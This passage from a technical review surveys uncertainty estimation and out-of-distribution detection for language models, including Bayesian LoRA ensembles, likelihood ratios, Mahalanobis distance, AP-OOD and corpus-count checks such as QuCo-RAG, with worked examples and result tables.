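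The Bayesian methods also need more computation or memory to run. Ensembles, BLoB and TFB run the whole network once per sample, here ten times for each question. Laplace-LoRA avoids these repeated runs, but Samplawski and colleagues found that the memory it needed to answer questions rose steeply with model size. Yang and colleagues had reported only 1 to 5 percent of extra memory, but they measured fine-tuning and the curvature estimate.

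Most of these results concern the calibration of the averaged probability, and so provide little evidence about the entropy split. Temperature scaling can improve calibration with one set of weights, but it creates no disagreement to measure. The tests also used questions with fixed options, and Wang and colleagues list generated text as an area for further work. (In Ou and colleagues' comparison of 21 methods, the text-only scores Deg and EigV did best overall.)

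### Adapters share a base model

Every adapter in an ensemble, and every sample from BLoB, Laplace-LoRA or TFB, uses the same frozen W₀. Training normally starts with B at zero, so each adapted model initially gives exactly the same answers as the base model. If the base model learned a misconception in pre-training and the fine-tuning data don't cover it, nothing in training makes the adapters disagree about it, and they may all give the wrong answer a probability of 0.97. The mutual information would then be close to zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. Calibration figures don't show how often this happens.

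Yang and colleagues' case for adapters is a partial reply. They argue that base models are already reasonably well calibrated because pre-training datasets are so large, while fine-tuning often relies on little data and causes overconfidence. Disagreement between adapters can then indicate which questions the fine-tuning data did not settle, but not whether the base model had its facts right.

Tan and colleagues found that different models often make different mistakes, so combining different base models would address the objection more directly. But running several large models gives up much of the saving that adapters provide.

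A deeper problem is that an ensemble's members can agree about something the data leave unknown. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a game in which a hidden coin toss decides which of two answers is 90 percent likely on a new type of question. The data come from an old type of question and contain no information about the toss. An ensemble that represented this uncertainty faithfully would have half its members at (0.9, 0.1) and half at (0.1, 0.9), with a mutual information of 0.368, like the first ensemble in the table above.

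Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this game. The best single prediction when the toss is unknown is (0.5, 0.5), and training moved every member towards it. As the members came to agree, the ensemble's mutual information fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

Young also proves that ensemble members can disagree too much. In a linear model with more weights than training examples, the variance between members grows with the square of the size of their random initial weights. Doubling that size quadruples the apparent uncertainty, even though the data are the same.

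Neither result comes from a language model or an adapter. Young also acknowledges earlier work showing that ensembles can sample the posterior correctly if their initial weights come from the prior and training keeps them anchored to it. The criticism applies less to Laplace-LoRA and BLoB because they derive their spread from an explicit prior and the data, not from random seeds alone, but their results then depend on how well the researcher chose the prior.

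### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

A simpler version of Young's game challenges the usual definitions. In this version, the hidden toss completely determines the new answer. The mutual information is then ln 2 = 0.693, so all of the uncertainty counts as epistemic under the formula. By the usual definition, more training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. Here, more of the old questions would never reduce it, but one example of the new type would remove it entirely. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that requires data from a different source.

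One could object that "reducible" was only meant as reducible by *some* possible data. Young replies that many systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the same source, which would be wasted effort in this game.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that the terms of the entropy split are only estimates and can be very poor ones. Suppose someone is about to toss a coin and considers every possible bias equally likely. The total entropy is 0.693 nats and the average entropy over the possible biases is 0.5, which leaves a mutual information of 0.193 as the estimate of reducible uncertainty. If the coin is fair, the entropy will approach 0.693 nats as tosses accumulate, so none of the uncertainty was reducible. If it has two heads, the entropy will approach zero, so all of the uncertainty was reducible.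 The estimate is right on average over the possible biases but wrong for both of these coins.

One proposed definition starts from a decision and its loss function, and measures how much the expected loss would fall after collecting data in a specified way. It works for any learning method, but in practice someone still has to estimate what the new data would look like.

Bickford Smith and colleagues nevertheless defend mutual information as a way to choose which examples to label next. In their experiments, choosing examples this way led to better models than choosing those with the highest total entropy. They suggest it works because it tracks how much the next label will reveal about the weights, even when it poorly estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove.

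Samplawski and colleagues used uncertainty to choose training examples for Qwen3-VL 8B on the task of matching a plotted curve to its equation. They trained an adapter on ten labelled examples, used its uncertainty to pick ten more, and repeated the process from scratch. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than ordinary adapters. However, the Bayesian methods chose examples by mutual information and the ordinary adapters by total entropy, so some of the advantage may come from averaging the predictions rather than choosing better examples.

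## The view that inputs should be compared with the training data

A model that is well calibrated on one set of questions may not be on another, so researchers who hold this view compare the input with the training data. They argue that if a prompt is unlike the training data, a system should treat the answer as unreliable, even if the model is confident and gives the same answer repeatedly.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC news articles and then gave it articles from CNN. A common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted", which is fluent but useless. A check on the input can flag a problem before the model writes anything, and it can be fast. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution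 Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, ran a check on prompts to Qwen3 4B that added 5.4 milliseconds per prompt.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

The formal definition uses a density threshold. Let p(x) be the probability of a text x under the distribution that produced the training data. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, define the OOD inputs as the set

{x : p(x) < ε},

where ε is a small number that someone has to choose. Nobody knows p for real text, so a detector computes a score that should rank texts in roughly the same order. Developers then often set the threshold so that 95 percent of held-out familiar texts pass.

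Researchers also distinguish far shifts from near ones. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) call a shift far when the text comes from another domain. For example, "Who was the first American in space?" is far from a set of opinions such as "Nelson's intentions are good". A shift is near when the text stays within the domain but belongs to a new category, as when a banking assistant built for transfers gets a question about an account balance. Ren and colleagues use the words a little differently. For their BBC summariser, news from other publishers is near, and forum posts and chat conversations are far. A result on "near" shifts may therefore concern a new topic in one paper and a new source in another.

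### Why likelihood alone fails

The definition suggests detecting out-of-distribution text by computing its probability under a model of the training data and flagging it if the probability is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that this method can fail badly with images. Models trained on photographs of subjects such as dogs and trucks assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on.

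Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, point out a second oddity in such models, which never generate the pictures to which they assign such high likelihoods. Their explanation is that a region can have a high density and still contain very little total probability.

A biased coin shows how this can happen. Suppose it lands heads 60 percent of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But more than 10²⁸ sequences have 60 heads and only one has 100, so in practice nobody sees 100 heads. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would rate 100 heads as the most normal result.

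Length causes a cruder version of the problem in text. Suppose a model gives each token of a familiar 300-token post a probability of 0.3, and each token of an unfamiliar 20-token sentence a probability of 0.05. The log-probabilities are 300 ln 0.3 = −361 and 20 ln 0.05 = −60, so the unfamiliar sentence looks far more likely. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. They used posts to online discussion groups (20 Newsgroups) as the familiar texts and much shorter sentences from film reviews (SST-2) as the unfamiliar ones. The likelihood from Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.008, which means that the film-review sentences almost always scored higher than the posts.

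Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens, but it can fail too. Ren and colleagues used the perplexity of their BBC model's summaries to tell CNN/DailyMail articles from BBC ones, and the AUROC was 0.424, a little worse than guessing. If anything, the summaries of the unfamiliar articles had lower perplexity. Stock sentences like the copyright notice may be part of the reason, since a model can assign them high probability whatever the article is about.

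The details of training seem to affect how badly perplexity does. Ren and colleagues also trained an English-to-French translation model, and its perplexity had an AUROC of 0.343 for detecting texts about information technology. Hofmann and colleagues trained the same type of model on the same data, but for 100,000 steps instead of 2 million, and got 0.913 on that subject.

### Dividing one likelihood by another

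Zhang and colleagues start from a theorem in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose familiar inputs come from a distribution p_in and unfamiliar ones from p_out. Of all detectors with the same rate of false alarms, the one that catches the most unfamiliar inputs flags x whenever

p_out(x) / p_in(x)

is above a threshold. Using the likelihood alone amounts to assuming that p_out is the same for every x, in other words that unfamiliar inputs are random strings. Real users send ordinary language on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a base model, which has learned from a vast range of text, as a stand-in for p_out. The same model after fine-tuning on the familiar data stands in for p_in. The score is

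S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x),

and its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

log S(x) = Σ [log p_base(x_t | earlier tokens) − log p_fine-tuned(x_t | earlier tokens)].

A long text has a low probability under both models, so much of the effect of length cancels in the ratio. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on contracts. A long contract clause has a log-probability of −250 under the base model and −200 under the fine-tuned one, so log S is −50. A short recipe has log-probabilities of −60 and −70, so log S is +10. The recipe would seem more familiar than the clause if the developer used only the fine-tuned model's likelihood (−70 against −200), but the ratio correctly flags the recipe.

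These are the AUROCs for Llama 2 7B. The first three rows are far shifts and the last three near ones.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE (short passages for testing inference) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD (requests to an assistant) | Requests outside its categories | 0.960 | 0.994 |
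| SNIPS (requests to an assistant) | Weather and restaurant requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 (150 types of request) | Requests of no listed type | 0.821 | 0.917 |

The far shifts are too easy to show differences between good detectors, since a distance score from RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, had also reached 1.000 on two of them and 0.990 on the third. On CLINC150, which is harder, the ratio's FPR95 was 0.384, and a competing method that used the labels for all 150 types had an AUROC of 0.982.

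The lemma guarantees the best detector only if p_out is correct, and the base model is a poor stand-in for p_out on some inputs. On a collection of text messages, with no spam available for training, the plain likelihood detected spam better than the ratio did (0.960 against 0.866). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings, which make spam unlike the natural language that the base model learned. On the Enron collection of emails, the ratio did better (0.991 against 0.721). When they fine-tuned the stand-in on spam, the ratio reached 0.999 or more on both collections, but spam was then no longer an unknown kind of input for the detector.

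The ratio also works poorly on short questions, because they contain so little text to compare. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, with general yes-or-no questions as the unfamiliar inputs. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.130 when computed on the question alone and 0.614 when computed on the model's answer. MetaMath's answers to such questions can be odd enough to show that the questions are unfamiliar. Asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States, it divided 30 states by 50 and concluded that the answer was 30. But using the answer means that an unsuitable question can't be stopped before the model responds.

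The method requires the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and the base model each assign to every token of the input. A developer who fine-tuned a downloadable base model and still has it can easily get these. The method also requires a good base model. Earlier work with GPT-2 found that the ratio performed worse than a rival method, and Zhang and colleagues attribute their better results to larger models.

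### Distance between hidden states

Ren and colleagues compare hidden states instead of probabilities. Their summariser, PEGASUS, reads the article with one network and writes the summary with another. They average the reading network's final hidden states over all the tokens of an article, which gives one vector z. They do this for 10,000 of the BBC articles and compute the mean μ of the vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new article is

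MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

It measures how far z lies from the mean relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. Strictly, it is the squared distance, but squaring doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose z had only two numbers, a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8. The formula then becomes

MD = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

| Point | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
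|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 3.6 / 0.36 = 10 |

The second point is half as far from the mean in Euclidean distance but more than twice as far in Mahalanobis distance. In the training data the two numbers usually rise and fall together, so a point where one is high and the other low is unusual even if it is close to the mean.

Some texts are far from the training data only because they are unusual by any standard. Ren and colleagues adjust for this by fitting a second Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to a broad collection of web pages (C4). The relative Mahalanobis distance is

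RMD(z) = MD(z; μ, Σ) − MD(z; μ₀, Σ₀).

If an unusual BBC article has a distance of 40 from the BBC data and 55 from the web data, its relative distance is −15. A forum post with distances of 30 and 12 has a relative distance of +18. The article is farther from the BBC data, but the forum post has the higher relative distance and so counts as the stranger of the two. This correction works much like Zhang and colleagues' ratio. The negative log density of a Gaussian is half the Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the relative distance is the logarithm of p_web(z) / p_BBC(z), up to scaling and a constant.

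The table gives AUROCs for the BBC summariser. Ren and colleagues also computed the relative distance for the hidden states of the summaries, and the last column gives those results.

| Unfamiliar data | Perplexity of summary | MD of article | RMD of article | RMD of summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (near) | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Newsroom, 38 publishers (near) | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
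| Reddit stories (far) | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| SAMSum, chat conversations (far) | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The relative distance makes the most difference on near shifts. For CNN/DailyMail, the shift is easier to detect from the summaries than from the articles, perhaps because a bad summary looks very different from the human-written ones in the training data. A simple classifier trained to tell BBC articles from web pages did even better on CNN/DailyMail articles, at 0.997. However, its scores for near and far shifts largely overlapped, while the relative distance placed other publishers' news between BBC articles and chat. That ordering is useful to a developer who would accept CNN articles but not chat logs.

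With the translation model, detection clearly failed only on legal texts. The relative distance of the input had an AUROC of 0.389 for them, compared with 0.957 for verses of the Koran and 0.969 for film subtitles. The distance for the translated output had an even lower AUROC, 0.355. Ren and colleagues found that 48.8 percent of the distinct words in the legal sample also appeared in a sample of the training data, the highest share for any test set. The model also translated the legal sentences better than held-out sentences from its own training source. The legal texts were labeled OOD only because they came from another collection. By the density definition they may not be OOD, so the mistake may be in the label rather than the detector.

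### One Gaussian and one average

Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as a single cloud around one mean. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) object to this because familiar sentences formed several clusters when they plotted the hidden states of translation models. If the training texts gathered around (−3, 0) and (3, 0), for example, their mean would be (0, 0). A new text at that point would have a distance of zero and pass as familiar, even though there are no training texts there. In classification, researchers avoid this problem by fitting one Gaussian per class, but text generation has no obvious classes.

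Their own detector, Rainproof, uses only output probabilities. It averages the model's token distributions over a whole answer into one distribution, does the same for a set of familiar inputs, and takes as its score the smallest divergence between the new distribution q and any familiar one p. The divergence is usually Rényi's,

D(p, q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ p_i^α q_i^(1−α),

where i runs over the vocabulary and a lower α gives more weight to improbable tokens. Since a new input only has to resemble *one* familiar input, it doesn't matter how many clusters there are. A simpler version of Rainproof has no familiar set and compares each token distribution with a uniform one.

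| Shift (AUROC) | Mahalanobis | Rainproof, familiar set | Rainproof, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another language, such as Catalan for a Spanish model | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Another subject, such as medicine | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Another kind of conversation | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

These results support the objection for changes of subject, but the single Gaussian performs fairly well elsewhere. On languages, it beats the version of Rainproof that uses a familiar set, and on conversations it beats the uniform version. Low values of α worked best, which suggests that the probabilities of unlikely tokens carry much of the information about where a text comes from. Chatbot services that provide only the top few token probabilities would omit most of that information.

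Hofmann and colleagues instead object to averaging hidden states over a text. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, with hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has two tokens, with hidden states (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can distinguish them.

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling. It learns a vector w and gives each token z_s a weight proportional to exp(β w·z_s), so tokens pointing in the direction of w count for more. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of a familiar text have w·z values of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so the weighted average of w·z is 1.93. In an unfamiliar text both values are 0, so the average is 0. The squared difference between the two averages is 3.7, which makes the two kinds of text easy to separate.

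The full method learns many such vectors w_j and adds up the squared differences d_j² between the text and the training data as a whole. Training changes only these vectors, not the language model, and minimises

average of Σ d_j² over the training texts − Σ log ‖w_j‖².

The second term stops the vectors from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero. If β is 0, all tokens count equally. If there are also as many vectors as the hidden state has dimensions, the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

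Hofmann and colleagues report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar texts that a method wrongly accepts as familiar. On the BBC summariser's inputs, the average FPR95 over four unfamiliar datasets was 39.69 percent for Mahalanobis distance, 27.84 percent for the best earlier method in the comparison and 4.67 percent for AP-OOD. For CNN/DailyMail, it was 12.88 percent for AP-OOD and 74.20 percent for that earlier method.

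Detection was far harder in translation. When it relied on the model's output, the best earlier method was perplexity, with an average FPR95 of 77.08 percent. AP-OOD lowered this only to 70.37 percent, so about seven in ten unfamiliar texts still went undetected. The translation inputs are single sentences, which offer less evidence than a news article. The test sets also include the legal texts, which may not be unfamiliar, and news much like the training data, and better pooling can't help much if the texts hardly differ.

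### Larger models make the detector matter less

Most of these experiments used small, specialised models. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested the first LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They compared the hidden state of an input's last token with those of familiar examples. They used Mahalanobis distance and also cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

Without fine-tuning, both distances had AUROCs of at least 0.99 on far shifts at every model size. The near shifts split the request types within a single domain, banking or travel, into familiar and unfamiliar halves.

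| Model | Banking: Mahalanobis / cosine | Travel: Mahalanobis / cosine |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.896 / 0.891 | 0.895 / 0.887 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.905 / 0.903 | 0.942 / 0.922 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.895 / 0.910 | 0.926 / 0.928 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.951 / 0.956 | 0.959 / 0.976 |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on the familiar types | 0.958 / 0.964 | 0.980 / 0.978 |

Most of the improvement came with the largest model, and fine-tuning the smallest one achieved about as much. With only one familiar example per type, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell to exactly 0.5, because it is impossible to estimate how the data vary from a single example. Cosine distance still had an AUROC above 0.9 in both domains. Liu and colleagues think cosine distance works well because LLaMA's vectors point in many directions. On the full set of requests, the average cosine similarity between sentences was 0.47 for LLaMA 7B and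 0.999 for RoBERTa, whose vectors are so nearly parallel that the angles between them are of little use.

Barkley and colleagues brought this work up to date with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, without fine-tuning or class labels. They compared Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate detector, ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the hidden states of familiar texts. From this it estimates how steeply the log density changes around a new point (its gradient g) and how sharply it curves (κ), and computes

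T = ‖g‖² / κ.

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, T equals ‖z‖²/d, which is close to 1 for typical points but 0 at the peak of the density. A detector that flags unusual values of T would therefore also catch a point at the peak, the equivalent of 100 heads in a row, which a plain density score would miss.

With BERT, an older model, ReSCOPED was better on one dataset and Mahalanobis distance on another. With larger Qwen3 models, both detectors improved and the gap between them nearly disappeared. For a developer with a good recent model, the simple Mahalanobis formula may therefore be enough. Most of the paper's 59 combinations of model and task involve images, so the evidence on language is narrower than that total suggests.

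### When unfamiliar texts look closer

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, gives two reasons to be careful with good results like these. The first is again length. One score based on hidden states appeared to detect spam messages well, but its AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 after Saghir matched the spam and ordinary messages by length. Another score fell only from 0.890 to 0.828, so detectors differ in how much they rely on length. Zhang and colleagues used the same collection of text messages, so a difference in length could also have contributed to the plain likelihood's success in their work.

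The second problem is that unfamiliar texts can be closer to the reference data than familiar ones. Saghir summarised how Qwen3 0.6B's hidden states change from layer to layer in nine numbers per text, and computed each text's Mahalanobis-type distance from a reference set of 200 to 250 ordinary texts. On length-matched tweets, a classifier trained on labelled examples could use the nine numbers to recognise hate speech with an AUROC of 0.644. The distance, computed from the same numbers, had an AUROC of 0.444, which means that hate speech tended to be closer to the reference set than the other tweets were.

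The reason lies in how tightly each group clusters. For any group of texts,

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + the group's spread.

Suppose, in one dimension, that ordinary texts have their centre at 0 and a variance of 4, and unusual ones have their centre at 1 and a variance of 1. The average squared distance from 0 is 0 + 4 = 4 for the ordinary texts and 1 + 1 = 2 for the unusual ones. The unusual texts are closer to 0 on average, even though their centre is farther away. Saghir found this pattern in the hate speech data and in a set of toxic chatbot conversations. Giving both groups the same spread did not always help. It raised the AUROC for the toxic conversations from 0.457 to 0.572 but lowered the AUROC for spam from 0.742 to 0.636.

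Such reversals may not be common. Of ten other tests, five produced AUROCs clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. The tests also used a very small model and an unusual set of features. But a developer who has only familiar examples cannot tell in advance whether a reversal will occur.

Saghir calls hate speech OOD because it differs from the chosen reference texts, whether or not Qwen3 saw any in training. All the detectors in this section depend on a similar choice. Someone has to choose BBC articles, newsgroup posts or questions about bank transfers as the familiar data, and the distances, the fine-tuned model or the pooling vectors follow from that choice. Even the version of Rainproof that has no reference set needs familiar examples to set its threshold. The fine-tuning data are a natural choice for a specialised system, but a general-purpose model has no obvious reference.

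## Does an unfamiliar input predict a wrong answer?

A detector that can tell BBC articles from forum posts helps catch errors only if the model makes more mistakes on the forum posts. The meaning of "unfamiliar" is also unclear for a general-purpose model, which has no obvious set of familiar texts.

### What "unfamiliar" can mean for a web-scale model

The density definition of OOD is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the web. Most developers don't disclose their data, and a corpus of trillions of tokens from thousands of sources has no clear boundary even when it is public.

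The most literal test of whether text is familiar is to search for it in the training corpus. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, did this for RedPajama-INCITE, an open-data model with a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. They split test questions into short overlapping phrases and searched for each one. In NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, 21 percent of the four-token phrases and 44 percent of the five-token phrases did not appear in the corpus. The missing phrases across all their test questions included "asked king to send him", which is easy to understand. If a single new phrase made a question OOD, a large share of ordinary questions would count as OOD.

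A looser test is whether the subject is rare. This test would flag a question about an obscure village even if its form is familiar and its spelling correct, but not a question about Paris that is unfamiliar only because it is badly misspelled. A third test is whether the hidden states are unusual, whatever the cause. These tests can give different results for the same input.

Correctness is also a property of each answer, not of the input whose familiarity is being measured. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) point out in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, which makes it hard to label the prompt itself as safe or unsafe. They sampled 20 answers per prompt and counted the prompt as safe if at least 18 were close enough to the reference answer. A score computed from the prompt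 alone, such as one from a probe on the question, gives all 20 answers the same value.

### A small model with known training text

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided the problem of definition by training their own model, a version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters. They trained it only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typos, so any typo is unfamiliar to the model. Because the model reads one character at a time, a misspelling doesn't change how the text splits into tokens.

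The researchers put one typo in each of a chosen share of the words. They swapped neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or changed the capitalisation. To measure the effect on the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a hidden state x as a combination of a few directions from a long list. These directions are called features. The autoencoder computes

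z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, z contains the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstructed hidden state. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature strengths, so most of them end up at zero.

Suresh and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the same clean stories. They expected unfamiliar text to activate more features, to leave a larger reconstruction error, or both. Their "energy score" adds the two effects:

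F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i).

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the training text, and p_i is how often feature i is active in that text. Rare features raise the score most. With natural logarithms, a feature that is active 1 percent of the time has a weight of ln 99 ≈ 4.6, while one that is active half the time has a weight of zero.

The table shows AUROCs for telling stories with typos from clean ones.

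| Score | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Entropy, the only measure of the model's own uncertainty in the table, barely detected the lighter misspelling. The energy score changed with style as well as spelling. Its average was 528 for the training stories, 569 when half the words had typos and 600 for correctly spelled Shakespeare.

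This experiment shows that unfamiliar text can leave clear traces in hidden states. The small model only continues stories, so the experiment doesn't show whether those traces predict wrong answers.

### How much a perfect detector would help

Suresh and colleagues added typos to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. With typos in 5 percent of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent and GPT-4o mini's from 82.1 to 74.9 percent. The questions were otherwise the same, so the typos caused the extra errors. Some of the drop may have come from disrupting the models' memory of questions that had leaked into their training data. On a version of the test designed to exclude such questions, the drops were smaller but still clear, with Llama's accuracy falling from 53.7 to 46.3 percent when 75 percent of the words had typos.

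A model can still answer correctly when the input looks strange. GPT-4o mini got 69 percent of the original MMLU questions right when three quarters of the words had typos.

These figures also show how little a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs might reveal about errors. Suppose GPT-4o mini receives 100 clean questions and 100 with typos in 75 percent of the words, and a detector flags exactly the misspelled ones. At the accuracies above, the model gets about 18 clean questions and 31 misspelled ones wrong. The detector flags 31 of the 49 errors, or 64 percent, but also 69 of the 151 right answers, or 46 percent. For a detector that only says yes or no, AUROC is

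0.5 + (0.64 − 0.46) / 2 = 0.59.

The same detector has an AUROC of 1.0 for finding typos. It is weak at finding wrong answers because the model often answers correctly despite typos and often answers incorrectly when there are none.

How unfamiliar an input is doesn't reliably indicate the risk of a wrong answer either. Misspelling the first 5 percent of words lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, while misspelling another 70 percent lowered it by only 6.1 more.

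### Counting phrases in the training corpus

When a model's training data is open, researchers can test this more directly by counting how often the words of a question occurred in training. To do this for RedPajama-INCITE, Zhang and colleagues built a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are therefore next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. With 1.3 trillion positions, this takes about 41 halvings.

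For each question, the researchers counted phrases of one to five tokens and averaged the counts. They also tried a score that measures how predictable each phrase is from its beginning:

average of log [(count of phrase + ε) / (count of phrase without its last token + ε)],

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A third measure counted key phrases that GPT-4o had picked out of the question.

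One of their example questions is who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, "Published on Feb 21, 1848". These are the total counts for five of the question's three-token phrases.

| Phrase | Count in the corpus |
|---|---|
| Published on Feb | 12,812 |
| on Feb 21 | 28,923 |
| 21, 1848 | 4,649 |
| for the Communist | 56,306 |
| Manifesto | 1,616,091 |

This model splits "Manifesto" into three tokens, which contribute 94 percent of the average of about 344,000. A plain average can therefore make a question look familiar because of one common word, even if the detail that determines the answer is rare.

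When the 7-billion-parameter model answered questions from memory, the prompt counts predicted whether it would be right with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They had no measurable predictive value on CoQA, where the answer is in a supplied passage. The frequency of the *answer* in the corpus strongly predicted correctness on CoQA under exact matching, but less strongly under a more lenient grading rule. The model's average log-probability for its answer predicted correctness better than the counts on all three datasets.

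The researchers then trained small classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with and without the counts as input. The best accuracy rose from 0.776 to 0.781 on TriviaQA, from 0.712 to 0.728 on CoQA and from 0.642 to 0.733 on NQ-Open. The gain on NQ-Open is uncertain because the results varied widely between runs. The classifiers that used the counts also used the probability of the prompt, so the counts may not explain the whole improvement.

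Some of the improvement on NQ-Open also has little to do with missing knowledge. Asked when the Tower of London was finished, the model wrote only the marker that introduces a new question in its prompt, while the reference answer was 1078. The Tower is well known, so this is a familiar input with a wrong answer. In one classifier, a rule based on phrase counts caught 57 wrong answers, and the examples the researchers show from this group all consist of that same marker. A simple check for malformed answers would have caught these examples without a corpus.

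### Counting entities to decide when to look something up

Corpus counts look more useful in *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a system that determines when a language model should consult Wikipedia before continuing its answer. The main tests used OLMo 2, an open-data model with a pre-training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens, and an index that can count phrases in milliseconds.

The system makes two checks:

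1. Before the model answers, a small language model picks out the key entities in the question, such as people and films. If their average count in the corpus is below 1,000, the system retrieves three passages from Wikipedia and adds them to the prompt.
2. After each sentence, the system extracts its claims as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (film, directed by, person). It counts the stretches of about 1,000 tokens in the corpus that contain both the subject and the object. If any claim has a count of zero, the system looks up the subject and relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

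In one example, a model wrongly named Mario Camerini as the director of a film. A competing method based on the model's internal signals assigned low uncertainty to his name but high uncertainty to "II", which came from the question. The claim check caught the mistake because the corpus never mentioned Camerini and the film together.

The check leaves out the relation because the same relation can be worded in many ways, such as "employed by" and "worked at". A positive count therefore doesn't show that a claim is true. For example, a false claim that a film's lead actor directed it could pass if the corpus often mentions the actor and the film together. The check can also raise false alarms when the corpus uses another name, such as "NYC" for "New York City".

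Min and colleagues tested the system on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They measured exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference. Across three sizes of OLMo 2, the system scored 5 to 12 percentage points higher than the best competing method. The table shows what each check contributed for the 7-billion-parameter model on 2WikiMultihopQA, one of the two sets.

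| System | Exact match | Retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 20.1% | 0 |
| Retrieval once for every question | 23.7% | 1.00 |
| Entity check on the question only | 27.6% | 0.76 |
| Claim check on the answer only | 30.2% | 1.82 |
| Both checks | 32.7% | 2.61 |

The entity check, which uses only the input, raised exact match by 7.5 points on its own. This gain need not conflict with the AUROC of 0.6 in the RedPajama study, because AUROC measures only how well errors are detected, while exact match also depends on how well the system repairs them.

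A weak predictor of errors can still produce a gain of this size. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right, and a check flags 75 of the questions, including 12 that the model gets right. The check catches 63 of the 80 errors (79 percent) but also flags 12 of the 20 right answers (60 percent), so its AUROC is 0.59. If retrieval raises the number of right answers among the flagged questions from 12 to 20, exact match rises by 8 points. Flagging a question the model would have got right only adds an unnecessary search, as long as the retrieved passages don't mislead the model.

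The entity check triggered a search for only about three quarters of the questions, yet it did better than searching for every question. If the two systems were otherwise the same, the extra searches on more familiar questions did more harm than good. Entity counts may therefore be better at predicting where a search will help than where the model is wrong.

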